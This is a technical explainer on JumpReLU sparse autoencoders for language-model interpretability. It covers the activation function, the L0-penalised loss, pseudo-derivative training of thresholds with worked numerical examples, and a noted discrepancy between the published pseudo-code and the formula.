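# JumpReLU sparse autoencoders: learned thresholds trained with a direct L0 penalty

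## Sparse autoencoders and the problem a threshold solves

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few parts. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs mostly on language models, hoping that each part will match something a person can recognise, such as text in French or a mention of basketball. In a JumpReLU SAE, each part has its own learned threshold and enters the sum only when its signal exceeds it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the design in *Jumping Ahead* (July 2024).

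### Rebuilding an activation from a few latents

When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a vector of numbers called the activation. Single coordinates are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than the vector has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the resulting problem as interference, where a reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features present on the same input. The interference stays tolerable if only a few features are present at a time, and an SAE relies on the same sparsity to separate the features.

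An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $n$ coordinates, and the SAE has $M$ hidden units, or latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, have about 131,000 latents. The encoder computes a pre-activation $\pi_i(x)$ for each latent $i$. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero, and its output is the latent's activation $f_i(x)$. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its direction, the column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the early SAEs for language models, $\sigma$ was the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

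Suppose an SAE has five latents and reconstructs activations with three coordinates. Its decoder columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its decoder bias is zero. For $x$ = (1.2, 2.3, 0.8), the encoder returns 2 for latent four, 1 for latent five and 0 for the others. The decoder then computes 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8). This differs from $x$ only in the middle coordinate, by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01.

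Interference occurs even in this small example. The inner product of $x$ with the first decoder column is 1.2, although latent one contributes nothing to the sum. An encoder that took the inner product of $x$ with each decoder column would switch on all five latents. Training can find better encoder weights, but no linear map can cancel all the interference when there are more latents than coordinates.

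### Sparsity against fidelity

A short list of active latents is easier to read, and a longer one usually gives a better reconstruction, but neither is enough by itself. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of coordinates. They also note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent per input by giving every possible activation its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Researchers therefore compare methods by training SAEs of the same width at different levels of sparsity and checking which method reconstructs better at a given level.

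The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents active on an input. In the example above, L0 is 2. For a whole SAE, L0 is averaged over tokens. Fidelity has two common measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 5 and the SAE gives an error of 1, the FVU is 0.2. Delta LM loss is the increase in the language model's next-token prediction loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces the original activation and the rest of the model runs as usual.

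In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier paper from the same DeepMind group, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trained a ReLU SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-7B that used 27.8 latents per token on average. Splicing it in raised the model's loss from 2.54 to 3.03, a delta LM loss of 0.49. The paper reported fidelity as "loss recovered", which compares this damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. Zeros raised the loss to 19.59, so the SAE scored 97%. This measure overstates the SAE's fidelity. Gao and colleagues show this with their largest SAE, a 16-million-latent one for GPT-4, which scored 98.2% even though GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

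Good scores on sparsity and fidelity also don't show that the latents match anything the model uses. Even tests that examine latents more closely, by describing them in words or editing the model, can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several such tests.

### What an L1 penalty does to the activations

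Early SAEs for language models minimised

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. L1 replaces L0 because it has a usable gradient, so slightly lowering an activation slightly lowers the penalty. But L1 also penalizes latents that should be active, in proportion to how strongly they activate.

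Suppose a feature is present with strength $g$ and the SAE has a latent with exactly the right unit-length direction, so it could reconstruct the feature perfectly. If the latent's activation is $f$, the loss is $(g - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $f = g - \lambda/2$. In the example Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, $\lambda = 1$ and $g = 1$, so the SAE returns 0.5. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* that because the reduction is constant, weaker features lose a larger share of their strength, and a feature weaker than the constant disappears from the reconstruction.

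In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs using γ, the number by which all of an SAE's reconstructions should be divided to minimize squared error. A value of 1 means no bias, and anything lower means shrinkage. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the ReLU SAEs with most of their latents in use had values from 0.77 to 0.88, with the lowest value at the heaviest penalty. At 0.77, the reconstructions would need to be about 30% longer to minimize the error. Values were erratic in runs where most latents had gone dead (almost never active), with one as high as 2.18, so γ means little for an SAE that failed to train properly.

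Two experiments suggest that correcting the activations after training, without changing the penalty, recovers only part of the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a ReLU SAE for a one-layer language model and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to their own design remained. Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents fixed and solved for the activations that minimise the error. In ReLU SAEs, these activations were larger on average than the originals, as expected from shrinkage, but using them closed only part of the gap to Gao and colleagues' own design. The most likely explanation is that training with an L1 penalty also produces worse directions, which rescaling the activations cannot fix.

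The L1 penalty can also fall without the activations becoming sparser. In the five-latent example, the activations 2 and 1 give a penalty of 3λ. Dividing the encoder's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the decoder columns by ten changes the activations to 0.2 and 0.1 and lowers the penalty to 0.3λ, but the same two latents are active and the reconstruction is identical. Without a constraint, training could push the penalty towards zero this way, so researchers hold each decoder column to unit norm. Alternatively, they can multiply each activation by the norm of its decoder column inside the penalty, which cancels the rescaling. L0 needs neither fix because the number of active latents does not depend on their scale.

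### False positives, and why moving the bias does not help

L1 also does little to suppress latents that are barely active. An activation of 0.01 adds only 0.01λ to the L1 penalty, but it adds a full 1 to L0. A ReLU produces many such activations because interference means a latent's pre-activation is rarely zero when its feature is absent. Suppose the pre-activation varies between −0.3 and 0.3 when the feature is absent and is near 1 when it is present. A ReLU passes every positive value, so the latent is active on about half of the tokens where it should be off. With ten thousand such latents, thousands would be active on every token.

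The encoder bias offers a way out, at a cost. Lowering it by 0.3 brings all the noise down to zero or below, but it takes 0.3 off the true activations too. Scaling the result back up repairs the average and exaggerates the differences between one activation and another:

| Original pre-activation | Feature | ReLU | ReLU, bias lowered by 0.3 | The same, divided by 0.7 | Threshold at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
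| −0.2 | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | absent | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | present | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | present | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | present | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 1.2 |

The problem is that a ReLU measures a latent's strength from the same point at which the latent switches on. JumpReLU separates these two roles by returning zero for inputs up to the threshold $\theta$ and returning larger inputs unchanged. The last column of the table has neither false positives nor shrinkage.

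In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) named the JumpReLU function and added it, with a hand-tuned threshold, to already trained image classifiers to make them harder to fool with small changes to the input. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) had already trained autoencoders with the same function, which they called TRec, in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*. They justified using it by arguing that an ordinary hidden unit must both select a direction and encode its strength.

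The table is simpler than real data because its two ranges do not overlap. The Gated paper gives a harder example, in which the pre-activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A threshold at 0 lets through half of the noise, while a threshold at 1 still lets through about 16% of it and loses about 2% of the true activations. No threshold separates the two distributions perfectly, and the best one depends on their shapes and positions and on the penalty for an extra active latent, which is a good reason to learn a separate threshold for each latent from data.

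Rajamanoharan and colleagues offered their argument as an intuition and had not tested it on a real model. It assumes that the encoder direction is fixed, although training adjusts it, and that how strongly a feature activates matters. If features were simply on or off, the distortion in the table would be harmless, and one could round the activations. They guess that most features are close to binary but that the model's confidence in a feature shows up as the strength of its activation, so the exact value is worth keeping.

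Experiments with trained SAEs give some evidence that a threshold helps. Gao and colleagues found that using a light L1 penalty to train a ReLU SAE, and applying one threshold to all latents after training, sometimes worked better than reaching the same sparsity with a heavier penalty.

### Gated and TopK SAEs

Two designs from the months before *Jumping Ahead* already separated the question of whether a latent is active from the question of how strongly.

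A Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed in April 2024, has an encoder with two paths. For each latent, the gate path outputs 1 or 0, the magnitude path outputs a strength, and the encoder multiplies them. The paths share directions and differ only in scale and bias, so the encoder is mathematically equivalent to one with a JumpReLU, but it is trained differently. A gate that outputs only 1 or 0 passes no gradient back, so the L1 penalty is applied to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. This penalty alone would push the gates toward 0, so an auxiliary term trains the same values to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. The penalty does not apply to the magnitudes, and at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ stayed within 4% of 1 for the Gated SAEs with most latents in use. The second pass through the decoder increases the compute for each training step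 by up to 50%.

A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on k-sparse autoencoders, keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss needs no sparsity penalty, so nothing shrinks the activations, and the user sets L0 directly by choosing K instead of searching for a suitable λ. But every token gets the same number of latents, so a comma gets as many as a dense technical term even if it carries fewer features. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would rather constrain the average of L0 than fix its value on every token. The cut-off also depends on the other latents' pre-activations, so a latent with a pre-activation of 0.8 may be active on one token and inactive on the next.

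Penalising L0 directly, with a threshold for each latent, would let the number of active latents vary without affecting their strengths. But L0 changes only in whole steps. If a latent's pre-activation is 0.5, raising its threshold from 0.3 to 0.31 changes nothing, and L0 drops by one only when the threshold reaches 0.5. Gradient descent trains a network by following slopes, and the slope of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to decide which way to move the threshold. In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded from this that L0 could not be optimised directly, and they used it only for evaluation. Three months later, *Jumping Ahead* put L0 into the loss, using pseudo-derivatives in place of the true derivatives.

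## The activation function, the loss and one training step

A JumpReLU SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU SAE, plus one threshold per latent. Backpropagation cannot adjust these thresholds, so the training method combines a loss that counts active latents with a substitute rule for raising or lowering each threshold.

### The function and the loss

Write $H$ for the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. For a pre-activation $z$ and a threshold $\theta > 0$,

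$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

Each latent $i$ has its own threshold $\theta_i$, and its activation is $f_i(x) = \pi_i(x)\,H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$. The activation jumps from 0 to $\theta_i$ at the threshold, so an active latent never has an activation below $\theta_i$.

The loss for one activation $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

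Each term of the sum is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it is not, so the sum is L0. Each active latent therefore adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and keeping a latent active on a token lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error there by more than $\lambda$.

In both formulas, $\theta_i$ appears only inside a step function, so the derivatives of the reconstruction error and the L0 term with respect to each threshold are zero almost everywhere. Ordinary backpropagation would therefore leave every threshold at its starting value. The pre-activations also enter the L0 term only through the step function, so the encoder would get no gradient from that term either, and changing $\lambda$ would have no effect on the trained SAE.

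### Two pseudo-derivatives

Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this with a straight-through estimator, a rule that keeps a discontinuous function as it is in the forward pass and replaces its derivative with a chosen one in the backward pass. They define two such pseudo-derivatives with respect to the threshold, written with δ to distinguish them from true derivatives:

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta\theta}\,\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\delta}{\delta\theta}\,H(z-\theta) = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

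$K$ is a rectangle function, equal to 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ sets how close to the threshold a pre-activation must be to give a nonzero pseudo-derivative. With $\theta = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the window runs from 0.25 to 0.35. A pre-activation of 0.28 gives pseudo-derivatives of −3 for JumpReLU and −10 for the step function, and a pre-activation of 0.5 gives zero for both.

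When a rising threshold passes a pre-activation, the latent's activation falls by $\theta$ and L0 falls by 1. The pseudo-derivatives spread these drops evenly over a width of $\varepsilon$, which gives slopes of $-\theta/\varepsilon$ and $-1/\varepsilon$. These slopes are wrong for a single token, where the true slope is zero, but averaged over many tokens they estimate the slope of the average loss, which changes smoothly with the threshold.

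The method does not change the derivatives with respect to the pre-activation $z$. JumpReLU passes the gradient through unchanged if the latent is active and blocks it otherwise, much as a ReLU does. The step function passes no gradient to $z$.

### One step, forward and backward

The five-latent SAE from the earlier example can illustrate a whole training step. Its input is $x$ = (1.2, 2.3, 0.8), and latents four and five again have pre-activations of 2 and 1. Suppose latent two now has a pre-activation of 0.1, while latents one and three stay at 0. Every threshold is 0.11 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, a much wider window than DeepMind used, to keep the arithmetic readable.

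In the forward pass, latents four and five exceed their thresholds, and latent two is just below its threshold. The decoder reconstructs (1.2, 2.2, 0.8). The squared error is 0.01 and L0 is 2, so the loss is 0.01 + 2λ.

The backward pass starts with the gradient of the squared error with respect to $\hat{x}$, which is $-2(x - \hat{x})$, or (0, −0.2, 0). The decoder bias has the same gradient. For each decoder column, this gradient is multiplied by the latent's activation, which gives (0, −0.4, 0) for latent four and (0, −0.2, 0) for latent five. The columns of inactive latents have zero gradient.

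Next, the gradient passes back through the decoder to the activations. Its inner product with each decoder column is −0.2 for latent two, −0.16 for latent four, −0.12 for latent five and 0 for the other two. JumpReLU passes the values for latents four and five to the encoder. Both are negative, so gradient descent will raise these latents' pre-activations on this token, as it should when the reconstruction is too small. JumpReLU blocks the −0.2 for latent two because that latent is off.

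The last gradients to compute are those for the thresholds. Only latent two lies inside the window around 0.11, which runs from 0.085 to 0.135, so only its threshold receives a gradient. Latents four and five are far above the window, and latents one and three are below it. The reconstruction error contributes −0.2 × −(0.11/0.05) = 0.44 to the gradient, and the L0 term contributes −λ/0.05, or −20λ. If λ is 0.005, the total is 0.34, and gradient descent lowers the threshold, which brings the latent closer to switching on. If λ is 0.05, the total is −0.56 and the threshold rises.

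For any latent, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\delta\mathcal{L}}{\delta\theta_i} = \frac{2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}) - \lambda}{\varepsilon}\;K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The first part of the numerator estimates how much the latent reduces the squared error, and λ is the penalty for having it on. The estimate can be quite inaccurate on a single token. In the example it is 0.022, but switching latent two on at an activation of 0.11 would lower the squared error by only 0.0099, from 0.01 to 0.0001. The estimate is too high because the residual $x - \hat{x}$ comes from a reconstruction without latent two. If the pre-activation had been just above 0.11, the latent would have been on, the reconstruction would have overshot by 0.01, and the same expression would have given −0.0022. The average of the two estimates is the correct value, 0.0099. Training the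 threshold therefore requires tokens from both sides of the window.

In a real run, the software averages these gradients over a batch (4,096 tokens in DeepMind's experiments). The optimiser then updates all the parameters, and the software rescales the decoder columns to length 1.

### Which parameters the penalty trains

| Parameters | Gradient from the reconstruction error | Gradient from the L0 term |
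|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | from tokens where the latent is active | none |
| Decoder bias | from every token | none |
| Encoder weights and biases | from tokens where the latent is active | none |
| Thresholds | from tokens where the pre-activation is within ε/2 of the threshold | from the same tokens |

In the original method, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct the input from the latents that exceed their thresholds. A higher λ affects the encoder and decoder indirectly, because it raises the thresholds and so changes which tokens train each latent's weights.

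Training only the thresholds for sparsity is a design choice. Raising a latent's encoder bias by 0.01 switches on the same tokens as lowering its threshold by 0.01, so one could define a pseudo-derivative for the encoder too. In the discussion below its announcement post, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, DeepMind's team reported that pseudo-derivatives for the other parameters worked less well than using them only for the thresholds, but gave no figures. Other designs do train the encoder for sparsity. Anthropic's version, described in its Transformer Circuits Thread, replaces the L0 count with a smooth penalty on the activations, whose gradient reaches the encoder.

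The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so its effect can't be isolated by pairing it with a ReLU. When a reader of the post asked about this swap, the team answered that there would be no thresholds left to train, so the result would essentially be a ReLU SAE without a sparsity penalty. They had tried the opposite swap, keeping JumpReLU and replacing L0 with L1, and recalled that it gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, not significantly better than a Gated SAE's. This is weak evidence because it came from memory and without numbers, but it suggests that counting active latents contributes something beyond the threshold itself.

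A latent also stops learning if its pre-activation stays more than ε/2 below its threshold on every token, because neither loss term then gives any gradient to its encoder weights, decoder column or threshold. In the example, latents one and three received no gradient from the token. Low starting thresholds make this problem less likely early in training. DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents at the end of training, without any procedure for reviving them.

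### Implementation details

DeepMind's code, like Anthropic's version, trains the logarithm of the threshold and exponentiates it in the forward pass, which keeps the threshold positive. The logarithm also changes how quickly thresholds can move. DeepMind used the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a parameter moves on average by at most about the learning rate per step. At DeepMind's learning rate of 0.00007, doubling a threshold through its logarithm takes at least about 10,000 steps, or 40 million tokens. Training a threshold of 0.001 directly at the same rate could double it in about 15 steps.

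The decoder columns keep unit length throughout training. The L0 penalty does not require this, and the team later found that dropping the constraint left the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity unchanged, though they had not fully explored the other consequences. One consequence involves the pseudo-derivatives, which use a window of fixed width $\varepsilon$. Without the constraint, a decoder column could grow tenfold while the latent's pre-activations and threshold shrink tenfold. The SAE would compute the same function, but the window would be ten times wider relative to the pre-activations.

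At the start of training, the encoder's weight matrix is the transpose of the decoder's, a practice DeepMind took from Anthropic. Ignoring biases, each latent's initial pre-activation is therefore the inner product of the input and the latent's decoder column, so the latent initially responds to inputs that point in the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two matrices then train separately. DeepMind's SAEs also subtract the decoder bias from the input before encoding it, which made no difference or helped slightly, depending on the model and layer.

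λ starts at zero and rises linearly to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, or about 40 million tokens. The likely benefit is that latents have time to become useful before they have to justify their cost. At the outset the directions are close to random, so few latents reduce the error by much, and a full penalty would raise nearly all the thresholds. The learning rate has its own, shorter warm-up, from a tenth of its final value over the first 1,000 steps. DeepMind also switched off Adam's momentum, the running average that smooths gradients from step to step, after an early study found slightly better results with less of it.

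The logarithm keeps $\theta$ positive, but $\theta$ can still fall below ε/2, and the window then extends into negative numbers. The pseudo-code therefore applies a ReLU to the pre-activations before JumpReLU. This doesn't change the forward pass, and its stated purpose is to stop negative pre-activations from affecting the thresholds' gradients.

As printed, the ReLU does not exclude negative pre-activations from the threshold's gradient. It turns a pre-activation of −3 into 0, and whenever $\theta$ is below ε/2, 0 lies inside the window. The threshold then receives a gradient from every token with a negative pre-activation, including those that would be far outside the window without the ReLU. On each of these tokens the L0 term pushes the threshold up, which probably creates a soft floor near ε/2. To exclude these tokens, the code would have to set the pseudo-derivative to zero wherever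 the original pre-activation was negative.

### A discrepancy in the printed pseudo-code

The pseudo-code differs from the mathematics in a second way, which affects thresholds of ordinary size. In the formula for the threshold's gradient, both terms depend on the pre-activation. The code in the third version of the paper correctly passes the pre-activations to JumpReLU, but it passes JumpReLU's output to the step function that computes L0. This looks like a slip, because the accompanying text describes both functions as receiving the pre-activations. According to a comment in the code, the next line returns the pre-activations for the sparsity loss, but that line returns the thresholded activations.

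The slip doesn't change L0 in the forward pass, because an activation exceeds the threshold exactly when the pre-activation does. In the backward pass, a latent just below its threshold has an activation of 0, where the formula should use a pre-activation close to $\theta$. If $\theta$ is above ε/2, 0 lies outside the window, so the token contributes nothing to the L0 gradient and only tokens just above the threshold count. The reconstruction error's gradient, which runs through JumpReLU, still uses tokens on both sides.

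The five-latent example shows the effect. Latent two was off, with a pre-activation of 0.1 against a threshold of 0.11, so under the printed code the L0 term's −20λ disappears. The remaining 0.44 lowers the threshold however large λ is. Now add a second token, identical except that the latent's pre-activation is just above 0.11. The reconstruction error contributes −0.044 on this token, and the L0 term contributes its full −20λ. Averaged over the two tokens:

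| | Reconstruction error | L0 term | λ at which the threshold stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.198 | −20λ | 0.0099 |
| Printed code | 0.198 | −10λ | 0.0198 |

If pre-activations are about equally common on both sides of the threshold, a reasonable assumption for a narrow window, the printed code trains the thresholds with roughly half the λ that the user sets. The L0 gradient is also noisier because it is computed from about half as many tokens. DeepMind's team noted in the discussion of their post that very few pre-activations in a batch fall inside the window to begin with.

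With λ halved, a run labelled 0.02 ends up about where one labelled 0.01 should have, so the halving does not in itself make the SAEs worse when they are compared at equal L0. The discrepancy matters to someone who copies a value of λ from one implementation to another, or who reads λ as the exact penalty for each active latent.

It is not clear whether DeepMind's own SAEs had this problem, because the team trained them with an internal codebase and the pseudo-code is an illustration. The team promised fixes to the pseudo-code soon after the first version appeared, and in the paper they thank two outside readers for finding errors in an earlier version of it.

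The same pattern appears in code that people run. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, two open-source libraries, Dictionary Learning and SAELens, implement DeepMind's original method. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) included a copy of Dictionary Learning in the code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The JumpReLU trainer in that copy passes the thresholded activations to the step function, so its L0 term ignores tokens just below the threshold.

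The missing half of the gradient has a slightly different effect in the library, which does not use a fixed λ. The library penalises the squared relative distance between L0 and a target, so the pressure on the thresholds grows as L0 rises further above the target. With the default settings, which include a target of 20, an average L0 of 22 should exert the same pressure as a λ of 0.01. With half the gradient missing, L0 has to reach 24 to exert that pressure, so the SAE would settle somewhat further above its target than the formula implies.

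The copy in Pach and colleagues' code also differs from DeepMind's description in other ways. It trains $\theta$ directly rather than its logarithm, and the programmer wrote in a comment that using the logarithm gave poor results. It applies no ReLU to the pre-activations, and by default it warms up the sparsity penalty over 2,000 steps, compared with DeepMind's 10,000. Two SAEs labelled "JumpReLU" can therefore have been trained under noticeably different rules, even when nobody set out to change the method.

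## Why the pseudo-gradient estimates the slope of the average loss

A small change in a threshold almost never changes the loss on a single token, yet the pseudo-derivatives assign that loss a slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues justify this by considering the average loss over all the activations a language model produces, which training is meant to lower. They prove that this average has a slope with respect to each threshold, and that the batch mean of the pseudo-gradients is a standard statistical estimate of that slope.

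### How an average of steps becomes a slope

Suppose a latent has pre-activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 on four tokens. As its threshold rises from 0 to 1, the share of tokens on which it is active falls from 1 to 0 in four drops of 0.25, staying constant between drops. With four million tokens, there are four million drops, each so small that the plot of the share against the threshold looks like a smooth curve. The curve is steep where many pre-activations lie close together and shallow where there are few.

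Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold $\theta$. If the threshold rises by a small amount $\Delta$, the latent switches off on a share of about $p(\theta)\Delta$ of all tokens. The latent's average contribution to L0 therefore has slope $-p(\theta)$ with respect to the threshold.

The reconstruction error changes on the same tokens, but by an amount that varies from token to token. Write $r$ for what is left of the input after subtracting the decoder bias and the contributions of all the other latents. With the latent off, the squared error is $\|r\|^2$. With it on, the decoder adds the latent's direction $d$, which has length 1, multiplied by the pre-activation $\pi$, and the squared error becomes

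$$\|r - \pi d\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\pi\,d\cdot r + \pi^2$$

Having the latent on thus reduces the squared error by $2\pi\,d\cdot r - \pi^2$. The tokens that switch off when the threshold rises all have pre-activations very close to $\theta$, so each of them gives up a reduction of $2\theta\,d\cdot r - \theta^2$ and stops paying the penalty λ. Multiplying the average net change by the share of tokens affected, and dividing by $\Delta$, gives the slope:

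$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,I \mid \pi = \theta\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p(\theta), \qquad I = 2\theta\,d\cdot(x - \hat{x})$$

The vertical bar restricts the average to tokens whose pre-activation equals $\theta$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the reduction in error $I$ and write it with the full reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of $r$. The two expressions agree if a token exactly at the threshold counts as half active, a convention explained below.

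$\mathbb{E}[I \mid \pi = \theta]$ is the average benefit of the latent on tokens where it is about to switch, λ is the penalty for having it on, and $p(\theta)$ is the rate at which tokens switch as the threshold moves. Because $p(\theta)$ is a density, it is never negative, so whether the threshold should rise or fall depends only on whether the benefit exceeds the penalty. Tokens on which the latent is strongly active don't enter the formula, because the latent stays on for them when the threshold changes slightly.

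A better estimate of the slope would not help a latent whose pre-activations never come near its threshold, because $p(\theta)$ is zero for that latent, which makes the true slope zero too.

### Where the threshold settles

Consider a latent in an ideal case, where the rest of the SAE leaves exactly $\theta$ to explain along the latent's direction on every token at the threshold. Then $d\cdot r = \theta$, the benefit is $2\theta^2 - \theta^2 = \theta^2$, and the slope is $(\theta^2 - \lambda)\,p(\theta)$. Below $\sqrt{\lambda}$ the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. Above $\sqrt{\lambda}$ the slope is positive and the threshold falls. It settles at

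$$\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$$

which is about 0.024 for λ = 0.0006. Quadrupling λ doubles the threshold.

The same rule solves a simpler problem. Suppose a feature has strength $g$ and any nonzero activation adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss. An activation of zero leaves a squared error of $g^2$, and an activation of $g$ leaves no error but incurs the penalty, so the best activation is $g$ if $g^2 > \lambda$ and zero otherwise. Statisticians call this hard thresholding. The L1 penalty leads instead to soft thresholding, which causes shrinkage.

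Separate thresholds are useful because latents differ in how much interference they pick up. If every latent were ideal, all the thresholds would settle at the same value and the SAE would need only one. Suppose the feature is present on a share $q$ of the tokens at the threshold, leaving $\theta$ to explain, and absent on the rest, leaving nothing. Switching the latent on removes a squared error of $\theta^2$ in the first case and adds $\theta^2$ in the second, so the average benefit is $(2q - 1)\theta^2$. If $q = 0.75$ at every possible threshold, the threshold settles at $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, or about 0.035, instead of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If the feature is absent on half or more of the tokens at the threshold, the threshold rises however small $\lambda$ is.

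Usually $q$ itself changes with the threshold. Take the Gated paper's example of overlapping normal distributions, centred on 0 when the feature is absent and on 2 when it is present. Assuming that the pre-activation equals the feature's true strength whenever the feature is present, one can solve for the threshold at which the slope is zero:

| Share of tokens with the feature | λ close to 0 | λ = 0.5 |
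|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.79 | 1.90 |

In this example, making the feature rarer raises the threshold much more than raising λ to 0.5 does. When a feature is rarer, any given pre-activation is more likely to come from noise, so the pre-activation must be higher before turning the latent on lowers the average loss.

### Why the step equals one half at zero

The value of the step function at zero is normally arbitrary, but the formula for $I$ is correct only if $H(0) = ½$. In the ideal case, a token just below the threshold has the latent off, so the residual $x - \hat{x}$ still contains the full $\theta$ along $d$, and $I = 2\theta^2$. Just above the threshold, the latent is on and has removed that part of the residual, so $I = 0$. The true benefit is $\theta^2$, halfway between these values. Setting $H(0) = ½$ gives a token at the threshold half of the latent's contribution,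 which makes $I = \theta^2$.

The ½ comes from the square in the reconstruction error. Multiplied out, the error contains the squared activation $\pi^2 H^2$. Since $H$ is 0 or 1 everywhere except at the jump, $\pi^2 H^2$ has the same average as $\pi^2 H$, and the slope of that average is $-\theta^2 p(\theta)$. Backpropagation uses the chain rule, differentiating first the square and then the activation, which gives $-2\theta^2 H(0)\,p(\theta)$. The two results agree only if $H(0)$ is ½.

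Real pre-activations almost never equal the threshold exactly, so the convention has no direct effect on training. The same averaging happens because a batch contains tokens on both sides of the threshold, which is why the earlier example with latent two needed one token on each side.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

The slope depends on tokens exactly at the threshold, and a batch will usually contain none. The same problem arises in estimating any density from a finite sample, and a common solution is to count the samples near the point of interest. If 12 out of 1,000 pre-activations lie between 0.295 and 0.305, then 1.2% of the sample lies in an interval of width 0.01, so the estimated density at 0.3 is 0.012/0.01 = 1.2.

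Kernel density estimation generalises this count by giving each sample a weight that depends on its distance from the point:

$$\hat{p}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{\pi_\alpha - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of samples, ε is the width of the window, and the kernel $K$ sets each sample's weight. The rectangle function weights every sample in the window equally, which gives the simple count. *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017) describes the method as replacing each sample with a small bump and adding up the bumps. Rounder kernels give a smoother curve, but the kernel's shape affects the error far less than the width does.

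The slope of the average loss is a density multiplied by an average, $\mathbb{E}[I \mid \pi = \theta] - \lambda$. To estimate the product, one multiplies each sample's weight by its own value of $I - \lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big(I(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi(x_\alpha) - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Before the division by $N$, each term is the pseudo-gradient for one token, so the batch average that training already computes is the kernel estimate.

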